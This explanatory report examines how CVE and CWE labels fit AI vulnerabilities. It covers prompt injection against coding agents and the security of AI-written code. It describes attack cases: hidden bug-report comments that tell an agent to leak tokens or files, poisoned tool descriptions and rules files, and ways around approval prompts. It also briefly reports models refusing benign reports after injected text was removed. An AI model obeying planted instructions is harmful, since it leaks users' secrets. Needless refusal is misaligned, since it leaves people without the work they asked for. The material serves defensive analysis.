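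It is also uncertain how good the labels will be if AI tools choose them. At an online forum held by the CVE Program (2026) on July 30, 2026, Obinna Okeke of Bowling Green State University presented research showing that models are better at detecting vulnerable code than at choosing the right CWE entry. They may identify the correct family of entries but pick the wrong member. Okeke acknowledged that the research relied on existing labels, which may themselves contain errors. Still, if more labels come from models, counts of specific CWE entries will become less reliable unless people check the labels.

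Another speaker, Saeed Abbasi of the security company Qualys, argued that CVE information should show more clearly how vulnerabilities combine into an attack. That would help with AI tools, whose flaws often involve several steps. The forum reached no clear consensus on larger changes to the program.

### What data would settle the question

Fazelnia, Moshtari and Mirakhorli (2024), in *Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software*, propose a standard format for AI vulnerabilities and a database to hold them. An "AI bill of materials", a structured description of the model and its components, would accompany it. A format like this would make later studies easier, but to compare the three views it would need to cover a few particular points:

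- whether the attack still works if the model is taken out of the path
- where the attacker's text entered, and which component acted on the model's output
- which model and version the product used, and with what settings
- what the fix changed, and who made it

Ma and colleagues needed five people to read descriptions, code changes and discussions because no database recorded whether a model was necessary for each vulnerability. A yes-or-no field alone would save much of this work. Researchers could use it to calculate the share of vulnerabilities that required a model in any group of products and see whether that share is rising. They would still have to choose the group, but readers could see how that choice affected the result.

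Testing how well CWE labels fit would take more than better records. Researchers could give the same sample of flaws to several analysts and ask each for the most specific CWE entry that applies. If the analysts usually agreed on a base or variant entry, and that entry pointed to the repair developers made, this would strongly support the view that existing categories are enough. If they often disagreed or fell back on broad classes, CWE would need new entries or a separate list to supplement it.

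A further experiment could use the material that Ma and colleagues have already prepared, including tests that check whether a repair blocks the attack without breaking the product. Three groups of developers would get a description of each flaw with its CWE label. The second group would also get the OWASP category, and the third would get the data path instead. If the third group wrote better repairs, that would be direct evidence that the path helps. If all three did equally well, the extra classification might still help with planning and statistics, but would be hard to justify as an aid to repair.

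Both experiments would leave out the flaws that never got a record. CNAs could help by publishing short, anonymous summaries of the AI reports they reject, with the reason for each decision. Researchers could then see whether CNAs reject reports about model behaviour because nobody can demonstrate harm, because the vendor blames the user, or because company policy excludes them. Vendors have little incentive to publish this, and many would worry about revealing flaws they have not fixed. A trusted third party could hold the full reports and release only the totals.

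## Is prompt injection a software flaw or a property of language models?

Developers fixed all 41 LLM-in-the-loop vulnerabilities in Ma and colleagues' study by changing the software around the model, which suggests that prompt injection is an ordinary software flaw. But the same planted text can take over an agent when it runs one model and have no effect when it runs another, suggesting that the model is at fault. The answer affects who should act and whether CWE has put prompt injection in the right category.

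### How planted text steers a coding agent

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each step, the agent's program combines the vendor's standing instructions, the developer's request, the contents of files and the results of earlier commands into one sequence of tokens. The model calculates how likely each possible next token is. The program picks one, adds it to the end and repeats this until the output is complete.

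The model processes instructions and data by the same rules. The program usually inserts markers to show where the developer's request ends and a file begins, but the markers are tokens too. Companies train their models to give some parts of the sequence more weight, so a model asked to summarise a document will usually do so even if the document contains an order. This is only a tendency learned from examples, and new wording or an unusual context may defeat it.

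Databases can enforce a separation between commands and data. With a parameterised query, the usual remedy for SQL injection, the database parses the command without using the text the user enters.

Suppose the tennis club lets its coding agent answer bug reports. A stranger reports a broken calendar and adds a sentence asking whoever handles the report to include the site's settings file in the reply. The agent's program copies the whole report into the sequence. The model may then produce a request to open the file, as it might if the developer had asked, and the program opens it with the club's permissions. A comment in borrowed code or a response from an outside tool can have the same effect, because it enters the same sequence.

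*Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) describes a real prompt injection attempt from July 2026 against Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. The visible part of a bug report was an ordinary complaint about a crash. The rest was in a kind of comment that GitHub does not display to maintainers but that agents receive. The hidden text instructed the project's duplicate-finding agent to copy an access token to a place where later steps might expose it.

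### Direct and indirect injection

In direct prompt injection, the attacker types to the model directly. For example, CIRCL's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* lists a November 2026 flaw in OpsTree REMS, a monitoring product, that let logged-in users get the chat assistant to reveal its hidden instructions. In indirect injection, the attacker plants text that a model later reads while working for someone else, as the stranger did with the club's bug report.

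Indirect injection is usually the greater danger for coding agents because it lets a stranger who plants text use the developer's permissions. A developer who types a malicious request into their own agent gains little, since they could run the same commands themselves. The harm can also come faster than with a chatbot. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that a user can read and reject a chatbot's bad answer, but an agent may already have run the command.

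In *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants*, a review of 78 studies, Maloyan and Namiot (2026) add a third group for attacks on the protocols that connect agents to tools. For example, the model's input includes a written description of each tool to help it choose the right one, and a malicious toolmaker can hide instructions there. Most of these attacks work like other indirect injection, since the developer is again the victim of text that someone else wrote.

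### Failed neutralisation or a confusable deputy

MITRE lists CWE-1427 under command injection (CWE-77), which implies that a product should neutralise outside text before putting it in a prompt. This approach fits one of MITRE's examples well, in which a program asks a chatbot to explain the difference between two CWE entries and inserts whatever the user typed as their numbers. An attacker can type a number followed by more instructions. The program can prevent this by accepting only "CWE-" followed by digits.

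The tennis club cannot use that remedy because its agent must accept bug reports in ordinary English. An English instruction has no special characters to remove, and many honest reports also contain instructions, such as steps to reproduce a fault.

David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), calls the comparison with SQL injection dangerous in a December 8, 2025 post, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A language model does not inherently distinguish data from instructions, so prompt injection may never have a complete remedy like the parameterised query for SQL injection. Developers who expect one may leave their systems exposed.

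David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its privileges to do what they couldn't do themselves. CWE has long had an entry for this, CWE-441. Developers can fix the problem in conventional software, but David C argues that nobody can fully fix it in language models and, like OWASP, advises designers to limit the damage.

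MITRE classifies prompt injection as a software weakness, CWE-1427, but also places part of the fault in the model. Its entry notes that a model often has no way to tell which instructions are malicious, and the current version lists training as a stage where the weakness can arise. MITRE also advises analysts that a different entry may be needed when a product builds prompts from third-party sources it should not have trusted, as can happen in indirect injection. Read strictly, this advice could exclude many attacks on coding agents from CWE-1427.

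In the NCSC's account, David C defines prompt injection as developers combining their own instructions with untrusted content, then treating the response as if there had been a firm boundary between the two. On this definition, the lack of a boundary is a property of current models, and a product that relies on one has a software flaw. That seems the best answer to the general question, and it explains why a vendor can fix a particular vulnerability without making the model any harder to confuse.

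Sources still disagree over how well neutralisation works. MITRE rates cleaning the user's input as highly effective, which is reasonable for entry numbers but much too optimistic for bug reports. David C warns against blocking known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. Such filters also catch harmless text. Nakibly and Babo searched a month of GitHub posts for 3,721 phrases typical of injection and examined 123 matches after excluding some obviously harmless sources. They found that 116 of the 123 were false alarms, including ordinary English phrases and developers discussing security.

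The same instruction can be legitimate or an attack depending on who wrote it, so even a perfect reading of the words would not be enough to tell which it is. For example, a note telling an agent to skip a security check is configuration if a maintainer wrote it but an attack if an outsider did. Nakibly and Babo found 2,281 hidden messages to AI agents in GitHub issues (bug reports and requests), proposed changes and comments, and two-thirds came from projects coordinating their own agents. Defenders therefore most need to know who wrote the text, which supports the data-path view.

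### What the records call it

GitLab, a code-hosting company, published CVE-2024-3303 in February 2025. According to GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a list of records that cite CWE-1427, attackers could use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue. GitLab labeled it only as CWE-1427. The public description does not explain where the attacker's text entered, how the private contents got out or what the fix changed. A company with a similar product would therefore learn that prompt injection was possible, but not what to repair.

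CVE-2023-32786 is a vulnerability in LangChain, a framework for building software on language models. An attacker could use prompt injection to make the service fetch data from any address. MITRE describes this as a chain in which CWE-1427 leads to CWE-918, server-side request forgery. Aqua Security's *CVE-2023-32786* (2023) lists only CWE-74, the broad class for injection, perhaps because CWE-1427 did not exist when the record was published. The chain is much more useful because it shows both that a model was involved and that the server should have checked the address.

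The labels for vulnerabilities in newer coding agents are no more consistent. In *AGENTLENS*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) traced paths from text an attacker could supply to dangerous operations in five open-source agents, and then ran the attacks. They confirmed 44 vulnerabilities, 12 of which had CVE numbers at publication.

| CVE record | Agent | Type named | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
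| CVE-2026-10174 | Aider | Protection mechanism failure | A request leads the agent to skip the project's checks on new code |
| CVE-2026-10175 | Aider | Code injection | Instructions in a README file (a project's introduction) pass from the model that plans changes to the one that makes them |
| CVE-2026-10176 | Aider | SQL injection | A malicious coding standard leads the agent to write unsafe queries |
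| CVE-2026-10177 | Aider | Server-side request forgery | The agent tries to contact an internal address that an attacker supplied |
| CVE-2026-19058 | MetaGPT | Code injection | The agent imports an attacker's Python files without isolating them |
| CVE-2026-19059 | MetaGPT | Path traversal | The agent reads files outside its workspace |
| CVE-2026-19060 | MetaGPT | Code injection | A malicious coding standard leads the agent to write unsafe queries |
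| CVE-2026-81833 | Roo-Code | Code injection | Comments in retrieved code steer the agent |
| CVE-2026-81834 | Roo-Code | Code injection | Hidden comments in a README file steer the agent |
| CVE-2026-81835 | Roo-Code | Code injection | A response from an outside tool steers the agent |
| CVE-2026-81836 | Roo-Code | Cleartext transmission of sensitive information | The tool sends a login code without encryption |
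| CVE-2026-81837 | Roo-Code | Path traversal | A patch changes files outside the workspace |

Six of the 12 vulnerabilities are classified as "code injection", and none as prompt injection. In five of those six, an attacker plants text that steers a model. The other, CVE-2026-19058, is a conventional flaw that an attacker can exploit with ordinary Python code. The shared label hides this difference, which matters for defense because isolating imported files would not stop a README from steering a model.

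CVE-2026-10176 and CVE-2026-19060 describe nearly the same problem in two agents, but one is classified as SQL injection and the other as code injection. "SQL injection" describes the flaw in the program the agent writes. The flaw in the agent itself is that it trusts a coding standard from an unknown source.

Some CNAs assign a second CWE alongside CWE-1427. A record for DeepSeek-Reasonix, an open-source agent, also lists CWE-349, which covers accepting untrusted data along with trusted data and describes much indirect injection rather well. According to CIRCL, the record for Eclipse Theia, a platform for building code editors, adds CWE-829, which covers including functionality from an untrusted source.

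CWE-1427 fits best when a developer has put outside text where instructions belong. Vikunja's veans tool copied project titles and task descriptions word for word into the block that gave a coding agent its authoritative instructions, so any project member with write access could add orders there. Windsurf had a similar flaw because it added file names to the user's prompt. Both vendors could have avoided these flaws without solving prompt injection in general.

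Counts of CWE-1427 may also include mislabeled records. One of the 32 records CIRCL lists is for IBM i, an operating system. It describes a program that calls a library without fully specifying which one and doesn't mention a language model, so the label is almost certainly a mistake.

### Whether the model or the tool makes the difference

Experiments published in 2026 show that prompt injection depends on both the model and the tool around it, since changing either one affects how often attacks work.

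Nakibly and Babo kept the tool the same and changed the model. They took 43 real attacks they had found among 142.7 million issues, proposed changes and comments on GitHub, and replayed them against five models, with simulated tools and short instructions typical of each agent's job. Four models never followed the attacker's instructions. The fifth, OpenAI's small and fast gpt-5.6-luna, followed them fully or partly in eight cases (19%). Seven of the eight targeted agents that sort new issues, a job for which a small, fast model is a natural choice. The test covered only each model's first response, so it could have missed attacks that take several steps.

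*CARI* (2026) compares attacks on the same model in different agents. Attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 98.0% of the time in a minimal agent but 58.7% in Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial agent. For GPT-5.4-mini, the rate fell from 84.7% in the minimal agent to 61.3% in OpenAI's Codex. Some attacks failed completely in the commercial products, while others still worked every time. Success rates fell most for attacks that openly named sensitive commands or files, so the products may have been responding to the wording more than to the danger.

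A vulnerability in Amazon's Kiro Web shows the same interaction. In its record of the vulnerability, Amazon says the attack may work when the agent runs certain models, and lists five examples, including DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5. Although the choice of model affected whether an attacker could exploit the flaw, Amazon fixed it in the product without any action from customers.

Other studies measured different attacks, so their rates are not directly comparable:

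- Liu and colleagues put 314 sets of malicious instructions into files of coding rules and tested 2025 versions of Cursor and GitHub Copilot. Success rates ranged from 41% to 84%.
- *AutoRedClaw* (2026) found that standard indirect injection worked in 23.3% of cases on Codex with GPT-5.4 and 16.7% on Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5. But Claude Code also did less useful work during the attacks, scoring 36.7% compared with 70.0% for Codex.
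- Huang, Huang and Milani Fard (2026), in *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?*, tested seven tools in November 2025 with four attacks hidden in tool descriptions. Cursor was vulnerable to all four. Where other tools resisted, this was often because the model refused, so a customer who switched models might lose the protection.

These studies mostly used models that their makers have since replaced. They show that a tool can be vulnerable to prompt injection, but not how often attacks succeed against current products.

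The success of an attack also depends on what the user asks for. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Payload*, ran Codex 1,920 times on repositories that contained malicious code. Attacks succeeded in 45.5% of runs when the user asked the agent to run the tests, but in 8.6% when the user asked it to fix a bug. This is a borderline case of prompt injection because the attacker planted code that ran with the tests, and a person who ran the same tests would have triggered it too. Attributing the attack to the model confusing data with instructions would be misleading.

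### How well the defences work

Detectors that look for malicious text do poorly against attackers who adapt to them. Maloyan and Namiot compare published results for six detectors. In the original reports, fewer than 12% of attacks got past any one of them, but adaptive attacks succeeded 78% to 93% of the time. The exact figures may be unreliable, because the review is a secondary source and gives inconsistent totals for the defences it covers. The large gap is still good evidence that a low success rate for a fixed set of attacks is a poor guide to how a detector will perform against adaptive ones.

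Models that refuse are safer but may fail to complete their tasks. In the replay of real attacks, Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave no answer in 16 of 43 cases and Claude Opus 5.5 gave none in 22. Some refusals persisted after the researchers removed the hidden text. A project relying on such an agent would have to handle the unanswered reports some other way.

Removing hidden comments before the model received them stopped every attack that had otherwise succeeded in that experiment. This precaution is easy to take, but it leaves visible instructions in place and also removes the hidden notes that projects write for their own agents. Nakibly and Babo therefore recommend filtering by author, so that a project keeps its members' notes and removes those from outsiders.

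Asking the developer to approve commands gives only limited protection. Liu and colleagues describe flaws that let attackers act before the approval prompt appeared or turn on automatic approval. In their earlier tests, an agent without command-line access could still put harmful commands into source files, which the developer might run later. Written security rules are also unreliable. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, they led to more warnings but did not clearly reduce successful attacks, often because the warning came too late.

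The most promising defences work even when the model cannot tell instructions from data. David C recommends that a model's privileges drop to the level of whoever supplied the text it is processing. The tennis club's agent could then read a public bug report and draft a reply, but it could not open the settings file. CaMeL, a more elaborate design from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, fixes the plan of action from the user's request alone and restricts where outside data can go. Maloyan and Namiot report that it achieved provable security on 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a test set for agents.

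Such designs limit what an agent can do. If the club wants its agent to repair the site on the basis of public bug reports, the agent needs powers that the people writing the reports don't have. The club could require approval for each change, but some risk would remain. David C advises that a language model may be the wrong tool for systems where that risk is unacceptable.

### Which step the label should name

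An analyst could classify the leak of the club's settings file by the planted text, the agent's access to the file, or the final act of publishing it. Naming only the injection makes AI incidents easy to count but directs the vendor to the step that is hardest to secure. The vendor usually has something definite to fix if the label names only the final action, but that label can hide the model's involvement, as in the "code injection" records.

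The main label should therefore name the mistake that ordinary software could have prevented. If prompt injection was part of the attack, CWE-1427 should appear beside that label as the start of a chain. The table applies this rule to four cases.

| What went wrong | Main label |
|---|---|
| The product put outside text among its instructions, or accepted free text where it needed only a number | CWE-1427 |
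| The product used the model's output without checking it | The entry for that use, such as CWE-78 for a command or CWE-918 for a web address |
| The agent had access it did not need | CWE-250 |
| The agent needed its access, and each action was valid on its own | CWE-441, the confused deputy |

The last row is the least satisfactory because CWE-441 is a class, so it is less specific than a developer would like. But it describes what happened without implying that better neutralisation would have prevented it. If many records were assigned to CWE-441, MITRE would have good reason to add the missing entry for actions taken without human approval.

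A fairly simple experiment could test which label fits a particular vulnerability. Researchers would run the same attack before and after the vendor's fix, using several models, and then feed harmful model output directly to the tool, as if an injection had succeeded. If the fixed tool blocked both the attack and the harmful output, the label should name whatever the fix changed. If the attack stopped only when the researchers switched models, the product would still be relying on the model's resistance to injection, and no conventional label would fully describe the problem.

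The wider dispute over CWE-77 depends on whether anyone can build a model that keeps instructions and data apart. Researchers have trained models to treat the two as separate channels, and Maloyan and Namiot report that one such method, StruQ, cut successful attacks to under 2%. But the detectors also looked strong until attackers adapted. If a separation held up against determined attackers, it would be the equivalent of the parameterised query for language models. Leaving it out of a product would then be the same kind of mistake as the shop's unsafe search box, and command injection would be the right parent for CWE-1427.

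## Where the weakness lies when an AI tool writes insecure code

Suppose the tennis club's developer asks a coding assistant for a page where members can look up bookings by surname. The assistant might write the database query in either of these ways, where `surname` holds whatever the member typed:

```python
# Unsafe: the member's text becomes part of the command
db.execute("SELECT day, court FROM bookings WHERE surname = '" + surname + "'")

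# Safe: the database receives the member's text separately
db.execute("SELECT day, court FROM bookings WHERE surname = ?", (surname,))
```

The question mark in the second version marks a query parameter. Without it, the site is vulnerable to SQL injection (CWE-89), which the developer can fix by changing one line.

It is much less clear whether the assistant also has a weakness. It may have worked exactly as its vendor intended when it read the request, ran the model and displayed code that finds bookings by surname.

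### Whether CWE-1426 could apply to the assistant

CWE-1426 is the most likely entry, since it covers products that don't adequately check a model's output against the product's intended policy. But a vendor may have no policy on the security of suggested code. It can say that its assistant offers drafts and that developers decide what to use.

The case against the tool is stronger if the vendor promised a check. Schreiber and Tippe note that Amazon's CodeWhisperer had a built-in security scanner. If such a scanner should have caught the unsafe query but never ran, the assistant itself would contain a mistake that the vendor could find and fix. A slogan such as "Secure by design", which IBM used to advertise code assistance in its watsonx product, is weaker evidence because it is too vague to show what the company meant to check.

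It is harder for a vendor to argue that a coding agent's output is only a draft if the agent writes the query and publishes the site by default, with no review step. An analyst could then reasonably assign CWE-89 to the site and CWE-1426 to the agent.

CWE-1426 needs some limit of this kind because every model sometimes writes flawed code. If each flaw counted against the tool, the entry would apply to every coding assistant and wouldn't help vendors identify what to repair.

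### What researchers get when they ask for code

*The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (Andročec, 2026) summarises the best-known early test, which Pearce and colleagues published in 2022. They gave GitHub Copilot 89 scenarios based on the weaknesses MITRE considers most dangerous, and found that about 40% of the 1,689 resulting programs were vulnerable. They chose scenarios in which a mistake was likely, so the figure does not estimate how often Copilot's code is vulnerable in ordinary use. Copilot has also used much newer models since then.

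*Security of LLM-generated Code* (Morkonda, Selim and Assal, 2026) tested seven tools, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Google Gemini, on the same 81 plain-English requests derived from these scenarios. The requests asked for Python code without naming the weakness that each was likely to produce. Most of the 567 resulting snippets had at least one flaw, with rates of 73% for CodeWhisperer and 85% to 90% for each of the other tools.

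Those rates depend heavily on what counts as a flaw. Of the 995 flaws the researchers found, 381 were cases of CWE-200, exposure of sensitive information. More than two-thirds of these came from leaving debug mode on in Flask, a web framework. That is a serious mistake on a live site but common in sample code that developers run on their own computers.

The detection method also raises doubts. The researchers used CodeQL, a program that scans source code, to look for six types of weakness and asked GPT-4o to look for the other six. GPT-4o was itself one of the tools under test, and it produced 436 of the 995 findings. The researchers checked the findings by hand, but their discussion of SQL injection suggests that they may have counted some parameterized queries as flawed because the queries had no further checks.

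Kahn and Hastings (2026), in *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, asked ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Gemini each for three scripts that an office worker might request: one to collect product prices from a website, one to send emails from a template and one to sort files into folders. Claude Code then reviewed the nine scripts. The paper concludes that every script contained exploitable vulnerabilities and that the three tools were about equally risky.

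The instructions to Claude Code largely determined the first of those results. The researchers told it to list no more than five issues per script, and it listed 45 in nine scripts, the maximum. Such a limit can also hide differences between tools, because a script with five flaws and a script with 20 get the same count. Removing duplicates left 17 kinds of issue, including unused code, which is not normally exploitable. Nine of the 17 appeared in scripts from all three tools, so changing tools might not have helped much.

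The security vendor Veracode repeats a larger test as new models appear. Its *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), published in the summer, tested 11 new models on 80 tasks. The average pass rate was 56%, and the best model, GPT-5.5, reached 68%. In October, Veracode (2026) reported an average of 62%, with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol tied for first at 73%.

Vonk (2026), in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, describes the October test, in which Veracode had 18 models write Python, C#, JavaScript and Java without any instruction about security and looked for four types of flaw. The models avoided SQL injection 83.7% of the time, so something like the club's unsafe query still appeared in about one in six of the relevant tasks. They avoided weak cryptography 87.4% of the time, but cross-site scripting only 18% of the time. Those three rates had barely changed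 or risen by only three points since July, so most of the improvement must have come from the fourth type, log injection, in which outside text creates false entries in a program's log.

Veracode's claim of a record also needs some caution. The company said the previous high was 68%, but its mailing from a year earlier, reposted as *October GenAI Report* (2025), listed GPT-5 Mini at 72%. Unless Veracode changed the test or its scoring, the best result improved by only one point in a year. The average can also rise because Veracode tests a different set of models each time.

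### An experiment with 400 web applications

These tests mostly concern short pieces of code. Andročec studied complete web applications, changing only the tool and the prompt. He wrote 100 specifications, ranging from a page that greets a visitor by name to systems with several kinds of user. Claude Code (with Claude Opus 4.8) and OpenAI's Codex CLI (with GPT-5.5) each built every application twice, once from the specification alone and once with an added paragraph of security requirements, such as using query parameters and hashing passwords (storing a scrambled version that is hard to reverse).

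Several scanners examined the source code and the running applications. After Andročec set aside likely false alarms, 6,721 findings remained, an average of 16.8 per application. With the plain prompt, both tools averaged about 20 findings per application. The security paragraph reduced this to about 13 for Claude Code and 14 for Codex. After adjusting for the type of application, Andročec estimated the overall reduction at 35%.

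Most of the improvement was in basic settings, such as missing security headers (instructions a site sends to the visitor's browser). High-severity findings in the applications' own code also fell, from 103 to 54. But the number of high-severity warnings about outside packages rose from 198 to 344, because the agents installed about twice as many packages to meet the requirements. They often added login or session packages to applications that had no users to log in.

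The warnings per package stayed about the same, so the paragraph didn't lead the agents to choose worse packages on average. The extra warnings came from three packages that install many others. Twelve applications used alternatives to meet the same requirements and had no high-severity warnings, while the 67 that used at least one of the three averaged 5.1. This finding is promising but tentative, because Andročec didn't assign the packages at random and 11 of the 12 applications came from Claude Code.

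The experiment is good evidence that both tools can write safer code than they do by default. The vendors could therefore change the default, though this doesn't make it a weakness in CWE's sense. But the safer setting brought in more packages and nearly doubled the median time Claude Code took to build an application, from 180 to 350 seconds.

Andročec did not confirm that anyone could exploit the findings, so 16.8 is not a count of vulnerabilities. He also had each tool build each version only once, so it is unclear how much the results would vary between runs. A security paragraph may also help less in an existing project. He cites SusVibes, a test in which agents added features to real open-source software. Only 11.8% of the strongest agent's solutions were secure, and hints about the likely vulnerability did not solve the problem.

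### Code that developers have published

Code in public repositories shows what developers kept, including any corrections they made. The difficulty is knowing which parts a model wrote.

Schreiber and Tippe identified AI-generated code by searching for comments in which developers credited a tool, such as "by ChatGPT" or "using GitHub Copilot". They assumed that the AI-generated part of a file began at the comment. After they removed false matches, 7,117 files remained, and CodeQL flagged 12.1% of them.

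People who credit an AI tool in their code may not be typical developers. Schreiber and Tippe suspect that their sample includes many students and less experienced developers. People may also have written some of the flaws themselves, because nothing marked where the AI-generated code ended, and in half of the flawed files the first flaw appeared more than 43 lines after the comment crediting the tool. The programming language mattered more than the tool. For ChatGPT and Copilot, 16% to 19% of Python files had a weakness, compared with about 9% of JavaScript files. CodeQL checks for fewer types of weakness in Python than in JavaScript, so the number of checks can't explain Python's higher rate.

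Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Code in the Wild*, tried to identify AI-generated code from the code itself. They combined five detectors made for AI-generated text and applied them to changes in 1,000 popular GitHub projects and to more than 7,000 code changes linked to CVE records. This method can identify AI-generated code that nobody credited to a tool, but it is only as reliable as the detectors.

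On a test set with equal numbers of human and AI files, the combined detector found 72.2% of the AI files, and 71.6% of the files it labelled as AI really were. Its false alarms follow from those two figures:

false alarms per 100 human files = 72.2 ÷ 0.716 − 72.2 ≈ 29

If the detector made errors at the same rate on GitHub, it would label about 29% of files as AI even if people had written all of them. The study reports 25.4% for Java and 27.3% for C, which is compatible with no AI-generated code. It also puts AI's contribution at 60% to 68% throughout 2022, although ChatGPT came out only late that year. All the human files in the test set dated from 2008 to 2010, so the detector may partly be distinguishing old code from new. Its labels seem too unreliable to show whether AI or a person wrote a particular vulnerability.

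The study also misnames the two weaknesses it most often attributes to AI. It calls CWE-1236 "Use of Incorrectly Escaped Output", but the official name is Improper Neutralization of Formula Elements in a CSV File. That entry covers programs that export outside text to a file, where a spreadsheet may treat the text as a formula. The study calls CWE-916 "Use of a Broken or Risky Cryptographic Algorithm", which is the name of CWE-327. CWE-916 is Use of Password Hash With Insufficient Computational Effort, a weakness that lets an attacker guess passwords too quickly.

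If the numbers are right and only the names are wrong, the finding covers only spreadsheet exports and password storage, though the paper suggests it covers output and cryptography in general. The password finding fits what Morkonda and colleagues saw, since many of their tools hashed passwords with SHA-256, which is too fast for that purpose. They classified such cases as CWE-522, Insufficiently Protected Credentials, so two studies can label the same mistake differently.

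*Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) applied the scanner Semgrep to 675 AI-generated pull requests (proposed changes to a project) related to security. Of these, 104 (15.4%) introduced at least one problem. The most common was CWE-1333, a search pattern that can run long enough to stall the program. Some of the requests were still open or had been rejected, so not all of these problems reached a finished product.

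### Vulnerabilities traced back to an AI tool

The studies above mostly count what scanners report. Georgia Tech's SSLab instead starts from published vulnerabilities, and its *Vibe Security Radar* lists those it has traced to AI-generated code. ("Vibe coding" means building software by describing it to a model, often without reading the result.) From May 1, 2025 to March 24, 2026, it listed 78 cases out of 46,831 security advisories.

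According to the method page of Vibe Security Radar, the group starts with the change that fixed a vulnerability and uses the code's history to find who last edited the faulty lines. It then checks whether that edit carries a sign of one of 40 AI tools, such as a credit in the commit message (the note saved with each change). Finally, a language model judges whether the edit introduced the flaw, which removes cases where an AI tool only edited the same file.

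This is stronger evidence of a real vulnerability than a scanner finding, but it misses many cases. The group could examine a fix for only 24% of the advisories. The 78 cases are 0.17% of all the advisories and about 0.7% of those with such a fix. Neither figure measures the share of vulnerabilities that AI caused, because developers can remove a tool's credit and some tools never leave one.

In The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, Hanqing Zhao of the Georgia Tech group calls an earlier total of 74 a lower bound. His example is OpenClaw, which appears to be largely AI-written and had more than 300 advisories. The group could confidently link only about 20 of them to an AI tool.

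The number of cases has risen quickly. Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* reports about 18 in 2025 and 56 in the first three months of 2026, 35 of them in March. Part of this rise may reflect wider use of AI tools, or more commits that name them, so it doesn't show that AI-generated code is becoming less secure. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) found a similar rise in security fixes that showed signs of AI involvement. It identified 469 GitHub advisories with such fixes, nearly all from credits in commit messages. Two were from 2024, 36 from 2025 and 431 from the first nine months of 2026.

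It also doesn't show which tool is worst. Claude Code and Copilot account for most of the cases, but Zhao says this is partly because they leave the clearest signatures.

In each of the list's ten most recent entries, the CVE description names the finished software as the vulnerable product. The entry for MyTube, for example, describes how a stranger could gain administrator rights by registering a passkey. The tracker separately records that Claude Code wrote the faulty change.

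### Why the rates differ so much

| Study | What it examined | How it found flaws | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearce and colleagues | 1,689 programs from risky scenarios | CodeQL | About 40% of programs |
| Morkonda and colleagues | 567 snippets from risky scenarios | CodeQL and GPT-4o | 73% to 90% of snippets, depending on the tool |
| Kahn and Hastings | 9 office scripts | Claude Code | All 9 scripts |
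| Veracode, October 2026 | Tasks that invite one of four flaws | The company's own tests | 38% of tasks |
| Andročec | 400 web applications | Several scanners | 16.8 findings per application |
| Schreiber and Tippe | 7,117 files that credit an AI tool | CodeQL | 12.1% of files |
| *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* | 675 pull requests | Semgrep | 15.4% of requests |
| Georgia Tech SSLab | 46,831 advisories | Project history and AI signatures | 78 cases (0.17%) |

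The choice of task explains much of the range. Pearce, Morkonda and Veracode set tasks where a particular mistake was likely. A file on GitHub may only draw a chart or sort a list, which leaves little room for security flaws.

A larger program is also more likely to contain at least one flaw. If each piece of a program had an independent 5% chance of containing a flaw, a program of 20 pieces would have a 64% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.95²⁰). All of Andročec's applications had at least three findings, so if he had reported the share with any finding, it would have been 100%.

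The studies also count different things as flaws. A missing header, debug mode in sample code and a way to take over an administrator's account each count as one flaw. Scanners tend to find the first two more easily than a missing ownership check, like the one on the tennis club's site, because finding that requires knowing who should be allowed to do what. The best way to test whether a program is secure is to attack it. Andročec cites BaxBench, a test set of server programs, in which about half of the programs that worked correctly could still be exploited. BaxBench also used tasks chosen for their security risks, so it doesn't give a rate for all AI-generated code.

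The rates are useful for comparing tools or prompts within one study, where the tasks and scanners stay the same. None of them can be used as the probability that the next suggestion a developer receives will be insecure.

### Whether people would write safer code

Most of the studies don't compare AI with human developers doing similar work, so their rates don't show that AI writes worse code than people do, though they are often cited as proof of it. If a model fails 38% of Veracode's tasks, human developers might fail 20% of them or 60%.

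The few direct comparisons have mixed results. Perry and colleagues found that participants with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to think it was secure. Sandoval and colleagues found no significant difference, according to Morkonda and colleagues, although Schreiber and Tippe say that the participants with AI did better. Asare and colleagues compared code written entirely by models with human code and found them largely similar. All three studies are too old to settle the question for current agents.

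Wang, Yu and colleagues compare AI-written and human-written code, as far as their detector can separate them. They found no significant difference in severity, with a median CVSS score of 7.0 for vulnerabilities attributed to AI and 7.1 for those attributed to humans. Attackers could reach 86.8% of the AI group over a network, compared with 80.8% of the human group. But if the detector mislabels many files, the two groups are partly mixed, which would hide a real difference. The paper also contradicts itself on whether AI introduces more vulnerabilities than it fixes. In one passage, AI accounts for a larger share of the introductions than of the fixes in every language, while in another its share of the fixes is consistently higher.

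So AI-generated code has not been shown to be either worse or better than human code. A fair test would give Andročec's specifications to working developers and to current agents, allow both the same time for review, and have testers try to exploit the results without knowing who wrote them. It should also include developers who use an agent, since much software is now written that way. Even a tie would leave some cause for concern, because a developer who writes ten times as much code with an agent, at the same rate of mistakes per line, will publish ten times as many mistakes.

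### What would settle responsibility

The developer who publishes a product has to fix any insecure code in it, but that fix doesn't protect other people whose assistants write the same code. Zhao worries that millions of developers use the same models, so an attacker who finds one mistake can look for it in thousands of projects.

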